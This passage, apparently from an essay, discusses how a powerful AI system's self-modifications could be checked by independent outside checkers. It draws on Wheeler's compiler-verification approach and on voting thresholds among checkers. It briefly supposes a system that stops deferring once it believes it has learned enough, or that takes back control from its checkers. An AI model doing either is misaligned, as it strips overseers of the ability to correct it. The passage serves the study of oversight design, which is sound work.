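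Evidence can settle some disagreements. When two executables differ, someone can find the bytes that differ, work out what they do, and trace the mismatch to its cause. Wheeler notes that the cause might be a defect in the second compiler or a difference in settings, so a mismatch doesn't prove malice. Settling whether a drug works might require a trial that both sides accept in advance, but no such test will settle an argument with Caligula about whether suffering is good.

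An alternative is to let something other than the system decide. People or machines beyond the system's control could enforce a rule that no change takes effect until the outside checkers have approved it. This differs from designing the system to defer because it is uncertain about human values, since that deference may end once the system thinks it has learned enough.

If any one of ten checkers can block a change, and each independently objects to 5% of sound changes by mistake, together they will block about 40% of sound changes. Requiring three objections would reduce this to about 1%, but the system could then go ahead with a change that only two checkers had recognized as flawed. An objection might instead delay the change while both sides look for evidence, which works well unless the change is urgent.

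Somebody also has to choose the checkers and enforce their decisions. Wheeler suggests that several organizations could test compilers and publish their results, so that anyone who distrusted one could consult another. This works because no single organization controls all the others. A dominant system would have to deliberately give its checkers that independence, along with control over something it needed, such as the power supply to the machines that run its new versions. If it could take back that control whenever it was sure the checkers were mistaken, the check would still depend on its own judgment.
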